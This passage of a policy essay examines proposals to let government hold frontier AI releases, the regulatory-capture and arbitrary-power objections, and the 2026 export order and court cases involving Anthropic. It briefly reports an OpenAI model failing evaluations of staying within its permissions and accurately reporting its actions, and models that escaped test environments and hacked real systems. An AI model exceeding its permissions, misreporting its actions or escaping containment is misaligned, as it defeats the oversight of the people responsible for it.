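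Amodei changed his mind about how urgent regulation was because of Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted in April. Anthropic's summary of the essay, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, reports that the model found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Amodei now wants AI regulation to resemble the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Qualified third parties would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only over those four risks and with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

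The framework offers lawmakers several ways to do this. In the version closest to a release hold, an agency could act if:

- a developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
- the independent evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly; or
- the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards running.

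The agency could seek fines, or bar the developer from deploying further large models until it had corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also lists possible limits on the agency. Lawmakers could require it to go to court for each remedy, except for temporary orders against imminent dangers, which would lapse unless a judge upheld them. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk, and require it to apply the same standard to all equally capable models.

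With those limits in place, Commerce probably could not have issued the June order, since no independent evaluation is publicly known to have found a catastrophic risk in Fable. Rozenshtein similarly doubts that Amodei had in mind a letter that lacked standards and relied on disputed facts. The drawback of the limits is that if the evaluator and the developer both miss a danger the agency can see, the agency has to wait for one of them to notice.

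Amodei acknowledges another weakness. Based on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, he warns that under a fixed list of requirements, the ones that matter little may take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He responds that the risks are now clear enough to write rules for. That is fair for cyberattacks, given what Mythos Preview found, but less convincing for biological weapons and loss of control, which he says in the same essay "may" come soon.

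Not all other developers want governments to have this power. The federal framework OpenAI published in June would not let the evaluator block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI now asks for less on this point than Altman did in 2023. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Amodei has since gone further, outlining legislation in November that would also slow development.

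### Companies that held back their own models

Opponents of giving governments this power can reply that companies already hold back models they consider unsafe. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so in 2026, and in every case the company made the decision itself.

| What the company delayed | Reason it gave | What would end the delay | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities | Anthropic's own judgment; in June it put Fable 5 on general sale with heavy safeguards | Chosen partners could use the model and see its abilities |
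| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations | Nothing; OpenAI cancelled the launch | The public had OpenAI's description of the results |
| Training of Anthropic's next frontier model (November) | No specific fault; Anthropic wanted better security and alignment | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress, in January at the earliest | Outside evaluators work inside the company |
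| General release of new Anthropic frontier models (disclosed in November) | The classifiers that block misuse were below the company's standard | Better classifiers, as judged by Anthropic | The same evaluators |
| Full internal use of one Anthropic frontier model (disclosed in November) | Monitoring and controls needed strengthening | Further testing, as judged by Anthropic | The same evaluators |

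OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a company stopping a launch because of a defect. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, where it would have carried out more complex tasks with less human help. Astra did badly on two evaluations that matter a great deal for such work. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) explains that one measured whether the model stayed within the scope of its permissions, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision. OpenAI had itself set the standard that the model failed to meet, and it dropped the launch without promising a repaired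 version.

News reports often treated Anthropic's three November measures as one. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, which Anthropic moved from November to January. The headline of Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, attaches the delay to a model that was nearly ready. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) distinguishes the measures and notes that none of them affected models already on sale. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work. Its smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

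These voluntary steps cover more than a government release hold could. A hold takes effect when a model is released to the public, but a model can do damage earlier, while employees test and use it. Johnson reports that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their internal test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, which is why they suggested licences for development as well as deployment.

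The Astra decision also supports leaving release decisions to the companies. OpenAI found the fault with its own tests and gave up a major launch, even though US policy gave officials no penalty to impose for a bad result. A government with the power to hold the model would have needed the same test results to use that power. It might have been less likely to get them, because a developer that expects a bad result to trigger a hold has a reason to test less thoroughly. Anthropic's framework is meant to prevent this by making the tests compulsory and banning false statements about them.

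But a list of announced delays is a poor guide to how companies behave overall. It leaves out any launches that developers should have postponed but didn't, since no company announces those. It also covers only two developers, both of which have made safety part of their public image, and a government power to hold releases would matter most for a developer that cares less about safety.

The terms of the delays are also loose. Anthropic's training delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied, and commercial pressure can make a company easier to satisfy. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture work inside Anthropic with what the company calls "employee-like access". This is a real improvement on taking the company's word, but the evaluators have no power to keep the delay in place.

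Competition does seem to limit how long a company will wait. In November, Amodei recommended that the law make developers wait at least 60 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic, acting alone, adopted a 14-day wait. He called this an experiment and a first step, so competition may not fully explain the gap, but the gap is what one would expect if competition kept even a willing company from being as cautious as it thinks right.

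A government needs the power to hold a release only when it and the developer disagree, and June is the only such case so far. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April and would delay its own training in November, but in June it declined to withdraw Fable when officials asked. It may well have been right that the bypass was minor, but it was unwilling to wait on the officials' judgment as it did on its own. The voluntary delays are good evidence that companies can tolerate stopping a launch, but they don't remove the case for a reserve power over a developer that refuses. The strength of that case depends on whether officials would use the power with better judgment than the company they were overruling.

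## The regulatory-capture objection

Officials get much of their knowledge of AI from the companies they might overrule. Critics of approval regimes expect the leading labs to exploit that reliance.

### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His idea is now usually called "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in the article.

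Stigler argued that the state can protect existing firms' profits by restricting new entrants, whereas a cash subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. In interstate trucking, for example, firms filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates while the number of licensed carriers steadily fell. Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a compact group of producers organises more easily than a scattered public (ProMarket, 2021), so the producers usually win.

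Industries also use regulation against substitutes. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A developer that keeps its models on its own servers could similarly benefit from a rule that open-weight developers cannot meet, such as a requirement that developers be able to withdraw a model after release.

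But Stigler did not think regulation always favours the largest firms, because he found that small firms have more influence over political decisions than they would have in an unregulated market. When the US government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest received 3.8%. Even sympathetic readers think his general claim went too far, and a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

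Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and commentators diagnose capture far too readily. They ask anyone who alleges it to show three things:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's; and
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

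By this standard, profiting from a rule is not by itself capture, and having a motive is not enough either. Carpenter and Moss compare a motive to a quarrel before a murder, which is a reason to investigate someone but not to convict them.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. If special interests have made a rule worse but the public is still better off with it than without it, they call the capture weak and recommend repairing the rule. They call it strong only when the public would do better with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. An opponent of release holds therefore has to show that the holds benefit the leading labs and that the resulting harm to the public outweighs whatever safety the holds provide.

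### Costs that weigh more on small firms

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined licensing as one of four common proposals for regulating AI. They argue that a rule can fail because it does little about the harm it targets, or because it reduces that harm but damages something else people value. They think licensing could fail in both ways, by missing dangerous models and by concentrating the market in a few large companies. Part of their case rests on doubt that someone trying to make a bioweapon would learn much more from a language model than from a library. That doubt is hard to extend to hacking after Mythos Preview's discoveries, but their argument about competition doesn't depend on it.

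The regulatory-capture objection begins with cost. If getting one model approved cost $10 million in testing, paperwork and staff, to use an illustrative figure, a firm with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on approval. A firm with $50 million in revenue would spend 20%, which might be more than its entire profit.

Delay makes the difference larger, because the big firm can keep selling its existing models while it waits. If the small firm has only one product, six months without approval costs it $25 million in sales on top of the $10 million.

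Developers also update their models often, and Guha and colleagues ask when an update is substantial enough to need a new licence. If the small firm needed five approvals a year, the cost would equal its whole revenue, while the big firm would still pay only 0.25% of its revenue.

A size threshold changes the result. The table applies the $500 million revenue test from Anthropic's June proposal, on its own, to the same $10 million cost.

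| Firm's annual revenue | Cost of one approval with no threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.05% of revenue | 0.05% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 million | 20% | Nothing |

The smallest firm now pays nothing. The firm that has just crossed the revenue threshold bears the heaviest burden, paying about 40 times as large a share of its revenue as the leader. That firm may also have the best chance of becoming a serious rival. Growing from $499 million to $501 million brings in $2 million and triggers a $10 million bill, so some firms might prefer to stay just below the threshold or sell themselves to a larger company.

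Thresholds can also exempt the wrong models. Guha and colleagues point out that small models keep catching up with larger ones, so a limit based on computing power may miss models that regulators care about. A limit based on the number of users would have missed OpenAI, which was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customise. If lawmakers widen exemptions for newcomers, they rely more on newcomers' models being harmless.

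### Dependence on the leaders' expertise

Policymakers who know they don't understand a technology ask the people who do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that in AI, those people mostly work for dominant companies with a stake in the answer. Frontier AI has all three features that the paper says make an industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands.

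Writing a standard for a general-purpose model is also unusually hard. Guha and colleagues contrast it with designing a car crash test, which engineers can base on common accidents because they know how people use cars. When a developer finishes a general-purpose model, nobody knows every way it will be used. A regulator that has trouble hiring technical staff will be tempted to adopt the tests the labs already use.

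In June, Anthropic promised officials computing power and tests. Officials would find the offer hard to refuse, and the tests may well be good, but a company designs its tests around its own way of making models safe. For example, a rival that relies more on checking customers' identities than on classifiers might do badly on a test of classifiers even if its product were no more dangerous.

A size threshold does nothing about this problem and could make it worse. An exempt startup has little reason to send an engineer to months of meetings about rules that don't yet apply to it, so the leading companies may write the standard it will face once it grows.

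Licensing could also leave fewer outsiders able to challenge leading companies' claims about their own models. Guha and colleagues are especially worried about the influence of special interests in AI because licensing may put the most advanced models out of most people's reach. They add that open access has helped people find and fix security flaws in the past. They suggest that regulators first try a "sandbox", in which companies test new products under supervision, so that both sides learn before anyone writes binding rules.

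### Who draws the line

A company can gain from a law it did not write if the law requires what the company already does. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, for their 2024 study *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into regulation so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up.

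Amodei's proposals of November 2026 partly fit this description. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that he outlined five kinds of regulation for all frontier companies and pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily adopted some of them. For example, Anthropic already has outside evaluators working inside the company, so a law requiring them would add little burden. But the 60-day wait he recommends would make Anthropic wait much longer than the 14 days it has adopted.

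Some people who want strict regulation object when a market leader proposes the terms. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he notes that Anthropic is "currently winning that AI race" and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

The most important question for a release hold is which jailbreaks are tolerable. If officials suspend models based on the severity standard that Anthropic and its partners are drafting, a developer that was absent from the drafting could lose its product under a definition its competitors wrote. Even in good faith, the drafters might also rate the kinds of failure they know from their own models as minor.

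### The charge against Anthropic

People accused AI companies of seeking regulatory capture well before Anthropic proposed that government should be able to block releases. Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, both did so in 2023, the year Altman asked the Senate for licensing. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, argued that large companies were stoking fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Wei and colleagues doubt that some such accusations are sincere, and they cite Andreessen's and LeCun's among the examples that seem to serve the accuser's interests. Andreessen's firm invests in startups, and Meta was then publishing its models' weights. Having such interests doesn't make either their accusations or Anthropic's safety warnings wrong.

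On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in a reply on X to a post by Jack Clark, one of the company's co-founders (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Within a week, Amodei had rebutted the charge and the investor Reid Hoffman had defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

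The charge of regulatory capture was weaker then than it later became, because the state laws Anthropic supported were about disclosure, which costs a startup much less than waiting for permission to sell. In June 2026, Anthropic first proposed that government be able to block a release.

Sacks developed his objection on September 13, after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down by themselves. Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, and Sacks rejected suspending it "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He preferred to rely on product liability to discipline the companies and told them to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede it. That complaint does not apply to Anthropic's June framework, which would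 leave state liability claims in place.

In October Sacks criticized a draft bill, which he described as "Anthropic-written", that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as frontier. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A fixed limit catches more companies as computing gets cheaper. Anthropic's June proposal avoided much of this problem by combining the same figure with its test of revenue or research spending, and a bill without that second test would deserve the criticism. Sacks conceded in the same post that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", so his objection is largely about where to put the threshold.

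His response to Amodei's November plan was harsher. He called it obvious regulatory capture, and VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models. He said the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. The worked example with repeated approvals supports his argument if the rules cover those models. If the rules apply only to frontier companies, most makers of custom models would pay nothing.

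The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who has steered the president's AI policy to the industry's benefit. He defended the June order against Fable, so he accepts that officials may sometimes stop a model. His position is consistent if he is concerned about startups, because a one-off order imposes no routine costs on them, and the June order targeted a leading company. But such orders leave officials much freer to choose whom to stop.

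### What a company's support for a rule proves

Anthropic has lobbied for rules and would gain from some of them, but that does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires a shift in policy. VandeHei and Allen observe that eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, there were still no new laws, so policy had not yet shifted.

Intent is harder to judge, because a company might ask for strict rules either because it sincerely thinks its products are dangerous or because it wants to shut out rivals. The details of the rules it proposes are better evidence. Anthropic's June framework exempts small developers and assigns evaluators at random, which would be odd choices for a company trying to exclude startups or control its own examiners. These provisions are less reassuring about mid-sized rivals just above the exemption threshold, which would bear the highest costs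 relative to their size.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, yet it finds that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. It treats lobbying by other groups as an equal concern. Lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies may lose business to AI, and might press a regulator to hold back a model for reasons unrelated to safety. Such capture would hurt the leading labs along with everyone else.

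A rule can also harm small firms and still be worth having. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, accepts that regulation can improve health or safety on balance while reducing competition, according to Conversable Economist (2022). One example is the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer and led many smaller ones to leave the market. Even with good evidence that approval rules had entrenched incumbents in other industries, lawmakers would still have to decide how much competition to give up to avoid a catastrophe.

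But supporters of approval cannot dismiss the objection simply because nobody has proved capture. Carpenter and Moss set their standard for judging existing regulation, while lawmakers have to decide before there is any record to examine. Once a regime is in place, the companies that benefit will defend it. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to treat capture as a risk when they write the law.

### Capture that weakens rules

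Companies can also capture a regulator to get less regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and say recent concern about capture has mostly been about this kind. They think it is easier to organise, because almost every company can support lower costs, whereas a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others. AI companies are similarly divided over release holds, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's June proposals show.

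Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 to find out which kind of capture informed observers of AI policy expected. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, they asked what regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted, then showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently.

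Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One of the two reasoned that AI developers had not yet succeeded commercially. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row by September 2026, according to Karpf.

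Wei and colleagues also counted how many interviews identified each channel of influence as important:

- Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17. Companies warn that regulation would let China win an AI race, for instance, or publish safety policies that officials then treat as a starting point.
- Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners with officials, came up in 13.
- Influence through academia came up in 10, partly because university researchers depend on companies for funding and computing power.
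- Information management came up in nine. Interviewees gave the example of OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The study is small and records what experts believed, not how often companies got their way. It also predates any serious prospect of a release hold, so it offers little evidence of how companies would behave towards an agency that could take their products off the market. Still, it counts against the assumption that influential AI companies will mainly seek stricter rules.

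A weak regulator can be useful to the companies it supervises. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railway commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter is only one man's prediction, but an approval regime does face this danger. An agency that approved everything the leading labs submitted would stop no dangerous models, and its approval would make those models look safer than they were.

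Safety work by companies can have a similar effect. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies present protective technologies in ways that steer oversight towards voluntary standards under the industry's control. VandeHei and Allen report that on September 29, 2026, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to "self-police". It is not yet clear whether the accord prevents stronger rules or leads to them, but companies can break a voluntary promise more easily than a law.

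### Concentration without regulation

Startups would face a high barrier to entry even without an approval regime. One of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues, an economist at an American think tank, said that worries about regulatory barriers do not apply to "billion-dollar training runs". A $10 million approval would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion run. That fee would barely affect companies that can raise $1 billion, and the cost of training already excludes the others.

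This is a good reply for companies that train frontier models from scratch. But for a startup that adapts someone else's model for a few million dollars, the same fee could exceed the whole development budget. The reply also doesn't address the concern about delay, because a new frontier developer with no other product to sell must keep paying its staff and lenders while it waits.

Concentration also makes the other routes to capture easier. Stigler expected compact groups of producers to organise best, and there are so few frontier labs that they can all meet to agree on a standard. A regulator looking for independent experts will also find that many candidates have worked for one of the labs or hope to.

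## The objection from arbitrary power

The objection from arbitrary power is that officials will control the companies they supervise, the reverse of regulatory capture. Officials who can take a product off the market overnight can punish a firm for its opinions, go easy on a friendly firm, or demand favours in return for permission. They may not need to use the power, because a company that expects trouble will try to please them in advance.

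Capture mostly favours the leading firms, whereas officials can use arbitrary power against any firm, and in June they used it against one of the leaders. Someone who suspects capture asks which companies gained from a rule, but a charge of arbitrary power depends on whether officials had legal authority, gave reasons and treated similar companies alike.

Many of these critics would accept release holds under a proper statute. Rozenshtein thinks Congress has to set "meaningful standards and a defined process" if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, agrees that some capabilities will warrant serious restriction, but worries about officials making policy one enforcement action at a time, until the precedents work like a rule that nobody debated. The Commerce Department's June 12 letter is the obvious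 test of whether that worry is justified.

### The authority Commerce claimed

The letter was lawful only if Commerce had the authority to demand a licence by private letter and the activity it stopped counted as an export. Both points are open to dispute.

Commerce kept the letter secret, but Bloomberg published it on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The letter cited 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which covers exports that would serve the military intelligence of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. An order to stop supplying Fable to a Chinese military-intelligence agency would fit that section easily, but the June letter covered every foreign national who was not a lawful US resident, so Anthropic needed a licence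 to serve even a Canadian accountant. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

The Commerce Department's earlier letters of this kind usually concerned particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

The letter also cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This provision suits a new AI model better, because it is not limited to military intelligence or to a list of countries. The statute lists informing a person that an export needs a licence as an example of an interim control. But the same section sets out a process for identifying the technology first, which involves several agencies and public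 notice. The letter was secret and arrived without warning, which suggests that Commerce skipped that process.

Commerce might have had a simpler route if model weights had still been on its list of controlled items. The Biden administration had added them, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation".

### Whether using a model exports anything

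The deemed-export rule, which Commerce used to reach foreigners inside the United States, applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Commerce explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, so potential access is not enough. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. According to Harvard Law Review, it is a stretch to call Fable users' access a release, because they never see its weights, architecture or source code.

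The same problem arises with users abroad. The weights stay on American servers, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Some members of Congress apparently thought existing law did not cover this. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely.

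Commerce's best argument, which Rozenshtein sets out, is that the model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. If Fable writes attack code for a customer in another country, the customer has received that information, so the argument doesn't depend on whether using the model was itself a release.

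However, the letter named two models without specifying any kinds of output or which controlled items they would help someone build. Most of what people ask Fable has nothing to do with hacking. The argument could support a ban on sending attack code abroad, but it supports cutting off every foreign user only if Fable's filters could not separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, which was the fact in dispute.

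Commerce could also point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If distillation can copy a model's abilities, access to the model may amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review counters that a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the object code that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports.

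That comparison helps Anthropic less than it might seem, because the company has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' abilities through distillation. But distillation takes far more queries than an ordinary customer sends, so limits on query volume would address it without shutting out a French engineer in Boston.

Anthropic also has a weak argument, which is that Fable is exempt because the regulations exempt software that a company has disseminated widely, and Fable reached hundreds of millions of people. This conflicts with the position Anthropic's side has to take, that people who use Fable do not receive the software, because in that case Anthropic has not disseminated it.

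Commerce therefore had a reasonable case for controlling the weights, which some of Anthropic's foreign employees handle directly, and a plausible case for controlling dangerous answers. It had a poor case for stopping every foreigner from using the models for any purpose.

### Questions from Congress and a customer's lawsuit

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, Sam Liccardo, Ted Lieu, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick 12 questions. Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) asked for the legal authority and the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding, and whether Commerce had followed the public notice process. It also asked:

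- which technical evaluations Commerce had relied on, and who had prepared them;
- whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had held them all to the same standard;
- when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether they gave it the facts and a chance to fix the problem;
- what criteria would end the licence requirement, and who would decide; and
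- whether other developers had received similar letters or should expect them.

The members wanted answers by June 26 and offered to hear them in a classified meeting, so any reply may never become public. Lutnick let some organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. His letters to Anthropic that day and on June 30 did not answer the questions about standards.

Legion LegalTech, the American customer that sued on June 23, raised some of the same issues in court. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable, which it said was "integral to building and operating its platform". Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. It also argued that Fable and its answers may be "informational materials", which Congress has barred the president from restricting under emergency economic powers. The second argument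 is weaker because Commerce relied on the export control statute, which has no such bar.

The Next Web reported that Legion also signalled it would seek an injunction. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after the filing, which removed most of the urgency, and the press has reported no ruling since. Legion could still argue that a court should decide the case, because Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Until a court rules on Commerce's legal theory, the department can try it against another developer.

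### Whether officials singled out Anthropic

Suspicion of the June order comes largely from Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to lift its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk unless it agreed within three days. That label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts.

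On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company's people "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", announced the designation, and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on March 3.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results.

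| | Judge Rita Lin, Northern District of California (August 27) | D.C. Circuit panel, 2–1 (September 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes; it concerns covert sabotage by an adversary | No; it covers what a supplier does, whatever the motive |
| Free speech claim | Upheld; the government retaliated against criticism | Rejected |
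| Due process claim | Upheld; Anthropic had no chance to reply first | Rejected |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a weak government case. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later offered no evidence for this, and Anthropic showed that it cannot access or alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The only remaining reason was that officials did not trust a company that criticised them in the press.

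Lin also noted that officials had acted in ways that did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, an under secretary told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

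The D.C. Circuit majority gave the Pentagon more deference. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" so that Claude would not perform functions the Pentagon thought its contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). CCIA objects that this reasoning treats openly stated licence terms as hostile acts (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, but the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, took a similar view. She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

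Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That is a serious concern and a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. But it doesn't justify making contractors cut ties with Anthropic in work unrelated to the military, and the government conceded that no statute authorised that order.

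On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. The full court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree to rehear this one.

The dispute makes a hostile motive in June more plausible. Hegseth added to the suspicion by welcoming the export order as further proof that the Pentagon had made "the right move" when it threw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, also cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

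But Hegseth did not issue the June order, and other parts of the administration were on better terms with the company. By April, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it. The alarm about Fable came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Lutnick also lifted the controls after 18 days, which suggests that he wanted concessions rather than to ruin the company. The commitments he obtained went well beyond repairing the bypass.

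*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerability, which had damaged the government's trust. This could justify unequal treatment, just as a car regulator may reasonably order a recall from a manufacturer that refuses to fix a fault but not from one that is already fixing it. But trust was also the only argument left in the Pentagon's case before Lin. When officials judge a company's attitude in private phone calls, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company was reckless or merely disagreed with them.

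A published standard would make the comparison possible. Hoefer describes two that Commerce might have used. An incremental-risk standard restricts a model only if it materially adds to what an adversary can already do, so Commerce would have needed evidence that Fable offered attackers something other models did not. A capability-based standard restricts any model with a sensitive ability, so comparable models should have faced the same order. Commerce never said which standard it was applying. The public evidence therefore does not prove that officials punished Anthropic in June, but it gives other developers reason to think that staying on good terms with the administration matters as much as fixing their models.

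### What due process would require

The best defence of the June order, which Hoefer takes seriously, is that officials had to act before a dangerous capability spread.

Before the government labels an organisation a national security risk, the Constitution requires it to give notice, disclose the unclassified material it relies on, and allow at least a written reply. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew this rule from earlier D.C. Circuit decisions, including one from August about Hesai, a Chinese technology company. The government can postpone these steps if it shows a particular need for urgency. For example, officials can freeze a suspected terrorist group's assets without warning, because a warning would let the group move its money.

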